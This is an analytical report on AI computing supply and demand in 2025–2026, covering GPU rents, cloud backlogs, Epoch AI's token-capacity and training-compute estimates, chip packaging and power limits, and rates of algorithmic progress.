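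By August, customers were paying more for the same computing power on an H100 than on the newer B200. Silicon Data's price for a B200 was $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, or about $2.20 to $2.32 per H100-equivalent, compared with nearly $3 for an actual H100. Some customers stay with the H100 because their software is tuned for it or they need only a few chips. But more H100 customers would probably have switched if B200s had been easy to rent.

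Some, but not all, Chinese cloud providers also raised their prices. Alibaba raised its charges for AI computing by 5% to 34% in April 2026, and Tencent raised some of its prices by 5% in May, according to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm.

### Capacity sold in advance

In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. It asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, and half had none. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the prices they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

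Bookings can overstate demand because customers who fear a shortage hold on to chips they don't need. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up, even after price increases, and that some divided their clusters and sublet parts of them. Subletting puts spare chips to use, but it also shows that some customers had reserved more than they could use. If supply improved, these customers might all release their spare capacity at once, leaving the market with plenty of room.

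The largest cloud companies sell capacity years ahead. Microsoft had a backlog of $677 billion in signed but unfulfilled commercial contracts, 73% more than a year earlier, according to *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the quarter ending in September 2026. Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, rose 48%. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a backlog of $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's call with investors. Amazon (2026) reported AWS revenue of $46.0 billion for the quarter, up 39%, so the backlog equals more than three years of revenue at that rate.

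Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.3 million chips a year. He had said in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not provide enough capacity for all of the year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

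Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, credited business demand for AI. Sales of complete TPU systems also contributed. Google receives revenue from these sales when it delivers the machines, whether or not the buyer has work for them, so they are a less direct sign of use than hourly rentals.

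A backlog measures customers' promises to pay, and its growth can overstate or understate demand. Microsoft's backlog rose 73% in a year but fell slightly from $678 billion in June, and new bookings were 12% lower than a year before, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). This could mean that demand was weakening, or that Microsoft was delivering old orders quickly, which would fit the rapid growth of Azure. One very large contract can also raise the total for a year without any broader increase in demand. The backlog covers all of Microsoft's commercial business, including office software, so it isn't a count of orders for AI chips.

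### Usage limits and chips without power

In March 2026 Anthropic reduced how much subscribers could use its Claude models at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Limits like these can result from how subscriptions are priced. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for one question as for a thousand, so heavy users have little reason to hold back until they reach a limit. If Anthropic had charged by the token instead, some of the excess demand would have disappeared.

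If a service has twice as many users at midday as its daily average, a company that never turns anyone away must leave half its chips idle on average or find other work for them. Limiting use for a few hours may be cheaper. A company can also restrict customers while keeping chips for training, so a limit on one service doesn't mean that the whole company is out of chips.

Anthropic's shortage was probably real, because two months later the company rented all of Colossus 1. The deal also shows that one company can be short of computing power while another has some to spare. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, so a laboratory with enough money can expand by outbidding other users, even if chip makers deliver no extra chips.

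Chips can also sit idle while customers wait for them. In an autumn 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a lack of electricity was a bigger problem for the company than a surplus of computing power. He said Microsoft might have chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Such a shortage could end abruptly when several buildings open at once.

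### Epoch AI's comparison of tokens and capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people were using. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300 NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025 was running the open model Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips supplied about 40% of the world's peak computing capacity. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

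The calculation starts with an ideal rack of 72 GB200s. Suppose it serves *B* users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Two limits apply:

- The arithmetic takes 1.5 × *B* milliseconds.
- Moving the data takes 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds.

The rack spends most of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's 500 GB of weights 1,000 times, once for each new token. It can process one group's prompts while it generates another group's answers, so the slower of the two limits determines its speed. The limits are equal at about 869 users, when the rack produces 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 667,000 a second, its maximum.

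Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lost another 5 milliseconds at each step. These losses lowered its estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Most of the test runs used much smaller groups of chips, so the figure for a full rack is partly an extrapolation.

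For demand, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers process a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Most of these are probably input tokens, which a chip can process much faster than output tokens. The table converts the total into output tokens, using the mix of input and output in each type of request.

| Tokens in and out per request | Capacity, output tokens a second | Current use, output tokens a second | Capacity ÷ use |
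|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

On these figures, the chips could have handled all current use many times over, even if every request had been very long. Epoch AI claims enough capacity only for the two shorter types of request. In practice, much of this capacity was not available for inference. If half of the chips were training models, 30% of the rest were awaiting installation, use at the busiest hour was twice the average, and the typical model took three times as much computing as Kimi K2.6, capacity would fall from 13 times what was needed to three quarters of it. Those four figures are invented, but none is extreme. Chips other than Blackwell would add back some capacity.

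Epoch AI's second estimate of demand is based on software engineers' use of AI. Some at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. There are around 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all engineers used AI at Meta's rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, and at Apple's limit they would need 4 billion. With the longest requests, the higher figure is eight times the capacity of the Blackwell chips. But this is what engineers might use if their employers paid, and most employers may never allow $300 a day.

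The argument for a shortage depends mainly on growth. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, has grown about 10x a year. The ratio of demand to supply changes as follows:

Ratio after *t* years = ratio today × (demand growth ÷ supply growth)^*t*

If demand is half of supply today, it is 1.5 times supply after one year (0.5 × 10 ÷ 3.4) and 4.3 times after two. The result is very sensitive to both growth rates:

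| Demand growth per year | Supply growth per year | Yearly change in the ratio | Time for demand to catch up with twice as much supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.4x (Epoch AI's May estimate) | 2.9x | 8 months |
| 10x | 2.6x (recent growth in peak capacity) | 3.8x | 6 months |
| 10x | 4.6x (Inference Performance Index) | 2.2x | 11 months |
| 4x | 3.4x | 1.2x | 4 years |

The last row uses a later figure from Google. Its models processed about 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in autumn 2026, just over four times as many as a year earlier. This doesn't replace the figure of 10x, because it leaves out Google's own products, such as Search. But it suggests that growth can be much slower in one large part of the market. Amazon reports growth of nearly 17x for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, though some of that may be business that moved from other providers.

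Processed tokens are also a flawed measure of demand, because they count only the use that existing chips could handle. If tokens grew 10x while capacity grew 3.4x, the remaining factor of 2.9 came from smaller models, better software, chips moved from other work, or storing repeated text so that it isn't processed again. As long as those gains continue, token use can keep growing faster than capacity without a shortage. Some of the growth in tokens also came from lower prices, such as when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of the price of GPT-4.

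The count can also be too low, because it leaves out requests that providers refused and those that customers didn't make because they had reached a limit. Epoch AI accepts that its measures of demand are imperfect. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while ordinary users move to smaller ones, which may soon be as good as today's large models.

### BCG's 2024 forecast of plentiful computing power

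*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, September 2024), from the consultants BCG and Exponential View, forecasts that generative AI will not cause a lasting shortage of computing power. It combines deliberately high assumptions about demand with moderate ones about supply, and still estimates that answering requests to generative AI models will take only about 34% of the computing power of the world's AI data centres in 2028.

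To estimate demand, Azhar and colleagues assumed that 30% of large businesses and 20% of smaller ones would make substantial use of generative AI by 2028. They assumed each employee would initially use 10,000 tokens a day and also have one AI agent, whose use would grow from 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 to 2 million in 2028. The agents would run on models that use about 3 trillion parameters per token.

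Their forecast of supply seems to have been too low. They expected about 4 × 10³⁰ operations in 2028, with chips running at half their peak speed. About 128 million H100-equivalents could do that many in a year, and at recent growth rates the stock will reach that size around the end of 2027. If computing power was scarce in 2026, production falling short of this forecast was not the reason.

The forecast's assumptions about individual use were much too low for the heaviest users. Meta's employees averaged about 24 million tokens a day in early 2026, 12 times what the forecast assumed for an agent in 2028. The forecast implies a total of roughly 330 quadrillion tokens for 2028. By spring 2026, use had already reached a rate of 160 quadrillion a year, according to a later count by Exponential View. If that rate kept growing 10x a year, it would pass the 2028 figure in about four months.

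A second error had the opposite effect. Kimi K2.6 uses about one-ninetieth as many parameters per token as Azhar and colleagues assumed for agents, so each token needs far less arithmetic. The world therefore used many more tokens than they predicted, at a much lower cost per token. The 34% figure also left out training, peak-hour demand, and the memory that long requests take up, all of which contributed to the 2026 shortage.

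Azhar and colleagues were right about one limit. They wrote that a lack of electricity was more likely than a lack of chips to end the supply of cheap computing power. A year later, Nadella said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in.

### Whether the demand is sound

Demand for tokens may be high partly because AI companies sell them below cost. This is most likely with fixed-fee subscriptions, since serving a heavy user can cost more than the fee. Sales by the token may be more profitable. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on the GPT models it sells this way, excluding training costs.

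Microsoft has begun to charge some customers for what they use, which provides a partial test of demand. The number of customers paying this way for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in one quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Use of paid credits for agents on GitHub, its service for programmers, more than doubled. These customers kept using the services when each task began to cost them money, but the figures don't show whether the charges covered Microsoft's costs.

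Spending is growing more slowly than token use. On Amazon's Bedrock, spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly 7x in a year, while total tokens rose nearly 17x. If these companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, the average price per token fell by almost 60%. In that case, the 17x increase reflects cheaper tokens more than how much customers are willing to pay.

A second weakness is that a few companies account for much of the demand. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about 45% of its backlog came from OpenAI. Amazon's latest list of new cloud customers includes OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, all of which sell AI products or chips. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, one of its large customers. When a cloud company invests in an AI company that rents its chips, some of the investment comes back as revenue. The chips are still in use, but the demand lasts only while investors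 keep funding it.

A large laboratory's decisions can also affect the prices other customers pay. SemiAnalysis says laboratories were renewing their contracts for H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market for smaller customers. If one or two laboratories ran short of money, or no longer needed their old chips once their new clusters opened, tens of thousands of H100s could become available within months.

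Some token use may have little value. If managers treat tokens as a sign of productivity, their staff have a reason to run agents whether or not they need the results. Meta's average of a million output tokens per person per day is equivalent to about 2,000 pages, which is more than anyone reads. But much of an agent's output is intermediate steps and discarded code, so the volume alone doesn't prove waste. A company that had to cut costs could probably reduce low-value use quickly.

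Business surveys show much slower growth than token counts do. About 22% of American firms reported using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

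Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown far faster. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion in spring 2026. In August Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion by August 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September, but such a large jump in under two months needs confirmation.

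The surveys are compatible with the revenue figures because a survey counts a firm once whether it has one subscription or thousands of agents. An engineer who spends $300 a day on tokens for 250 working days spends $75,000 a year. About 870,000 such engineers, or 3% of the world's total, could account for all $65 billion of Anthropic's revenue. Rapid growth can therefore come from a small number of heavy users. Revenue could grow much more if other firms follow them, but it could also fall sharply if a few thousand companies cut their budgets.

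Heavy users may get good value for their money. SemiAnalysis, which used billions of tokens in a week at about $5 per million, argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise much further before customers cut back. But SemiAnalysis mostly does research, data work and coding, which suit AI agents unusually well, so its experience is poor evidence for businesses in general. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting an effect on profits stayed at 37%, which suggests that many haven't yet seen such a return. However, a company can save time on many tasks before its profits change, and the survey doesn't measure the size of the effect.

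Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was running at roughly $105–135 billion a year, far below AI capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion. Their revenue need not match that spending in the same year, because cloud companies also have other AI customers and data centres last for years. In September 2025, the consultants Bain & Company estimated that AI would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power and would fall $800 billion short, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Face $800 Billion Funding Shortfall, Says Bain Report*.

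By October 2026 investors were worried about whether customers would keep paying enough for chips over the years it takes to recover the cost of a data centre. Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over 12 months, and its shares fell 7% after it reported its fastest growth in cloud sales for nearly five years. Shares in smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius also fell that month, even as GPU rents rose. Rents reflect only what customers will pay for chips now, so the evidence for a shortage in 2026 is much stronger than the evidence that it will last.

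## What supply and demand imply for compute forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the size of the largest training run, because models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable. Forecasters have long projected that size by extending past trends. If chips stay scarce, chip production will partly determine how far those trends can continue.

### From chips to effective compute

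The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the product of four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with each chip running at 20% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second. The run would take about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is the product of chip count, chip speed, training time and utilisation, so their growth factors multiply. If a company doubles its number of chips, switches to chips 1.5 times as fast and trains for 1.2 times as long, its training compute grows 3.6x (2 × 1.5 × 1.2), provided utilisation stays the same. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount of arithmetic an older method would have needed for the same result. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 3x, effective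 compute grows 10.8x.

The same calculation can start from spending. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which combined the price of computing, the most anyone would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that chips would run at about a third of their peak speed and that performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years. That is growth of 1.3x a year, somewhat slower than the recent 1.49x.

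Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Higher spending and cheaper hardware explain this growth well. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and if each dollar buys 1.49x as much compute each year, compute would grow about 5.2x a year.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, and they cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used in the largest runs grew only about 2.4x a year. If total training compute grew 5x a year, the remaining factor of about two came mostly from longer runs.

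A developer with a fixed release date can train longer by starting earlier, but it then has to use older chips and methods. If newer chips and methods together multiply effective compute by *g* each year, a run of *T* years yields effective compute proportional to *T* ÷ *g*^*T*, which is greatest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. With hardware growing 2.5x a year and methods improving 3x, *g* is 7.5 and the best length is about six months. That is less than twice the length of a 100-day run, so a developer already training for that long has less than one doubling of run length left, unless it can add newer chips and methods during the run.

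A forecast that treats peak speed as useful work overstates training compute by a factor of 2.5 at 40% utilisation, equivalent to about seven months of growth at 5x a year. It still gets the growth rate right if utilisation stays constant. But if peak speed grows 2.5x a year while utilisation falls by a tenth each year because memory fails to keep up, peak speed grows 98-fold over five years and useful work only 58-fold. For inference, a forecast based on peak speed can instead understate growth. Capacity for AI agents recently grew 4.6x in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6x.

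### When spending sets the pace and when deliveries do

For most of the 2010s, developers could get hardware almost as soon as they decided to pay for it. Training compute for notable models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of this to higher spending. When hardware is this easy to get, a compute forecast depends mainly on how much executives will spend on one training run and whether their methods can make use of a larger run.

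When chips are scarce, a larger budget mostly moves chips from one buyer to another or raises their price. The world's total computing power can grow only as fast as manufacturers deliver chips and builders finish data centres. A forecaster who assumes that computing power grows in step with budgets will then overestimate it.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | Spending decisions and algorithms | Deliveries, and each company's share of them |
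| Data to watch | Budgets, funding and how much larger models improve | Packaging and memory output, chip shipments, power and construction |
| Typical price signal | Rents for existing chips fall as supply grows | Rents for old chips rise even though supply is growing |

In 2026 the industry as a whole was short of chips, but a single training run used so few of them that a large developer could still make its next run much bigger if it chose to pay.

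### One training run's share of the world's chips

The January 2026 count of 15 million H100-equivalents gives an upper bound on the size of a single run. If every chip trained the same model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, the total would be:

15 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10²⁹ operations

The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.5% of the bound. Training compute has grown 5x a year, while quarterly chip additions have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If the total stock of chips also grows 2.5x a year, the largest run's share doubles every year. Going from 0.5% to 100% takes about 7.6 doublings, so if these trends continued, the largest run would require every AI chip in the world in less than eight years.

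The starting share may be too low. Most published figures near 40% MFU use the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak in this calculation, so they equal about 20% of the 8-bit peak. At 20%, the bound falls to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and Grok 4's share rises to 1%. Companies also disclose little about their newest models, so one may have completed a larger run than Grok 4's. Each doubling of the starting share brings the end of the trend a year closer.

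### Limits per company and per site

No company can use the whole stock, so the limit on each company matters much sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column shows how many times larger than Grok 4's training run each developer's could be if it used all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit performance.

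| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Largest run, relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 24x |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 22x |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 16x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 14x |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 8x |

A developer also has to serve customers and do research. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the final run accounts for only a small part of what developers spend on computing power for research and development.

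If OpenAI could spare a quarter of its 2025 capacity, it could train a model with about six times Grok 4's compute. If training runs grew 5x a year and OpenAI's capacity grew 2.5x, the runs would outgrow that share in about two and a half years, or in a year and a half if training used 20% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its capacity each year, they would outgrow it in about eight years. A forecast therefore depends heavily on whether leading developers can keep expanding their capacity faster than the world's supply grows.

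OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing capacity faster than the world's supply has grown because they still use less than half of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their capacity grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's capacity instead grows 2.6x a year, its more recent rate, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing 4x a year.

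After that, the two companies could keep growing their compute 4x a year only if the whole industry did too. With performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, budgets would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, AI capital spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The size of the largest single site also limits training runs. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete a run of about 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak. That is about 20 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would pass that level around mid-2027. The next larger site in Epoch AI's list is Goodnight, which should provide Google DeepMind with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. A site in Cedar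 Rapids should reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Even Hyperion could do only about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, slightly less than the trend implies for January 2028.

This limit is less strict than the limit on each company, because developers can connect several sites. Connecting sites is easiest with reinforcement learning, since chips at one site can generate attempts at problems while chips at another update the model. If developers can't get the sites to work together well, though, they may have plenty of chips and still be unable to train a larger model.

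### Packaging, memory, power and building time

In 2025, shortages of packaging capacity and memory limited AI chip production more than the supply of logic dies did. A logic die holds a chip's arithmetic circuits, and manufacturers combine it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. Most high-end AI chips use a packaging process called CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The four companies could have taken more logic dies from makers of phones and ordinary computers, but there was little packaging capacity or HBM left.

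Packaging capacity is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI collected these estimates from industry analysts, including a forecast for the end of 2026:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4x |

Average packaging capacity in 2026 is about 1.6 times that of 2025, so to add 2.5 times as much computing power, manufacturers need about 1.6 times as much from each packaging wafer. NVIDIA's Rubin could provide more than this, since its peak speed is 3.5 times the B200's. But such a gain comes only when buyers move to a new generation, and packaging capacity would have to grow faster again for chip sales to keep rising 2.5x every year.

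The market for HBM grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Growth also slowed during this period. Quarterly sales tripled during 2024, but in the last quarter of 2025 they were about 1.5 times what they were a year earlier. These figures are in dollars, so they can rise because of higher prices even if no more memory is sold.

Logic dies could become scarce later. If the total computing power of AI chips has to grow 2.5-fold each year, and the computing power from each logic wafer grows 1.5-fold, AI chips will need about 1.7 times as many wafers each year. They used 12% of advanced wafer output in 2025, so at that rate they would need the equivalent of all of 2025's output in about four years. TSMC can build more factories, but each also takes about four years.

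Packaging data should give forecasters five to eight months' warning of a change in running capacity. A typical chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale and starts running three to six months after it. The connection isn't exact, because finished chips can remain unsold. NVIDIA reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China and could not sell there without export approval. These chips were equivalent to about 3.5% of all the AI computing power sold by then.

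Electricity may become the harder limit on a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if past trends continued, about nine times as much as the largest data centres of 2026. OpenAI expects its power capacity across all its sites to exceed 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open before late 2028 are already under construction or in advanced planning, and a forecaster can list them. Forecasts of computing capacity after that date depend more on spending decisions that companies have not yet made.

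### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power was likely to slow soon because each larger project takes longer to prepare. It defines the lead time as the time between planning a new model and deploying it, and estimates how it grows with the size of the investment:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
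| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times therefore grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. The argument's second step is that investors will not risk a thousandfold increase at once. They will pay for a smaller increase, wait to see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next. Longer projects delay that evidence and therefore the next investment.

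OpenAI had access to more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment when Epoch AI made this argument, and the amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI instead estimated about 2035 because it expected lead times to lengthen. The increase to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold, so lead times lengthen by less than two years. The delay reaches five years only because the waits add up from one investment to the next, so the forecast depends heavily on investors actually waiting.

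OpenAI's investors have so far kept funding rapid growth in its computing. The company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If it does, annual growth in spending will rise from 2.4x to 3.1x. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI avoids much of the delay in building data centres because cloud companies start them before it needs them, and it signs contracts for future capacity before it knows what its next models will earn.

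Some projects have also moved faster than Epoch AI expected. In its 2025 argument, it estimated that Meta would complete Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. The later list shows Hyperion as the largest site by January 2028, about three years after work began, though Meta may not have finished all of it by then.

Other evidence fits the argument better, including the long wait until another site overtakes Colossus 2. Even under the argument, developers could keep increasing training compute 5x for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Data from 2026 count against an immediate slowdown but can't rule out one in 2027 or 2028, when cloud companies may also find it harder to pay for construction out of their earnings.

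### CSET's forecast of 2022

CSET based its 2022 forecast of a slowdown on a trend OpenAI researchers had measured. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than 11x a year. CSET calculated that if this trend continued, training one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only 11 months later, in May 2027.

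CSET also compared the trend with the supply of chips. It estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that each could perform 163 trillion operations a second, a speed researchers had measured on NVIDIA's A100. By December 2025, a single model would need all of these chips for three years.

The supply figure was much too high. It included about 28 million NVIDIA chips a year, but NVIDIA sold only about 770,000 A100s, H100s and their Chinese versions between February and December 2022, according to Epoch AI's data. CSET had counted many weaker chips and acknowledged that its total was probably an overestimate. However, the trend was so steep that a tenfold error would change the date by only a year, as CSET noted.

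CSET's projected date was close to right. If GPT-3's training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from May 2020, a model released in July 2025 would have needed about 10²⁹ operations, the same as the upper bound calculated above for all the world's AI chips. CSET overestimated the number of chips but underestimated their speed, so its errors partly cancelled out. Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, used about a 200th of the compute that the trend implied.

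CSET showed that training compute could not keep growing 11x a year, but was less accurate about what would follow. It expected progress to depend far more on efficiency and specialised applications than on massive increases in computing power. Training compute instead kept growing about 5x a year. Showing that a growth rate cannot last does not establish which slower rate will replace it, and this also applies to forecasts that 5x a year cannot last.

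CSET doubted that better algorithms could make up for slower growth in hardware. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x per year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. Later estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for language models are mostly higher.

### How fast algorithms improve

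Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models by how well they predicted text and how much compute their training used. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to a 2.8x efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

Several later estimates are close to this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year by dividing the fall in the cost of running models that reach a given score by the fall in hardware prices. It uses only open models to reduce the effect of competition between sellers. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale and finds a rate somewhat higher than earlier work but broadly consistent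 with it.

The agreement between these estimates is partly misleading because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares three of them and questions what they measure. A method that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to train it, and a model can get better at predicting text without improving equally on a programming test.

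Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower figure, about 1.6x a year, with the amount of data and model size held fixed. This excludes gains from better balancing data and model size. Gundlach's earlier experiments also found that some new methods save more compute in larger models. If so, part of the apparent algorithmic progress depends on having more hardware, and a forecaster who multiplies algorithmic progress by hardware growth may count that part twice.

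At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match a level others have already reached falls by about 60x a year. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level on a general test index, the method picks out every model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then measures how fast the minimum fell. The 60x figure is a weighted average of these rates, with weights the author chose by judgement. Three of the levels the author singled out in the discussion had rates of 16x to 26x a year.

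Matching a level of performance can be much easier than reaching it first. A later developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and that output carries some of the benefit of the large model's training. The small model then needs much less training compute, but nobody could have trained it with so little before the large model existed. The 60x figure is therefore more useful for predicting how soon smaller companies will catch up than how fast the best models will improve.

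Better data may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given result probably falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also finds that changing some statistical assumptions can alter an estimate by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If companies use large models to produce that data, some of the computing happens outside the final run and isn't included in these estimates.

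The more methods improve, the less a slowdown in hardware matters. The table shows what happens to effective compute if training compute grows 2.5x a year instead of 5x:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Effective compute growth at 5x | Effective compute growth at 2.5x | Slowdown, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 8x | 4x | 33% |
| 3x | 15x | 7.5x | 26% |
| 10x | 50x | 25x | 18% |

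These figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate with less new hardware. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage could slow improvements in methods as well as growth in computing capacity.

### Two forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI has published forecasts for both supply and demand. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard shows 5x growth in training compute, larger data centres and higher spending, and Epoch AI writes that these trends "appear set to continue through 2030". For hardware, the dashboard lists recent growth in chip sales and performance per dollar, and says gigawatt-scale sites take two years to build.

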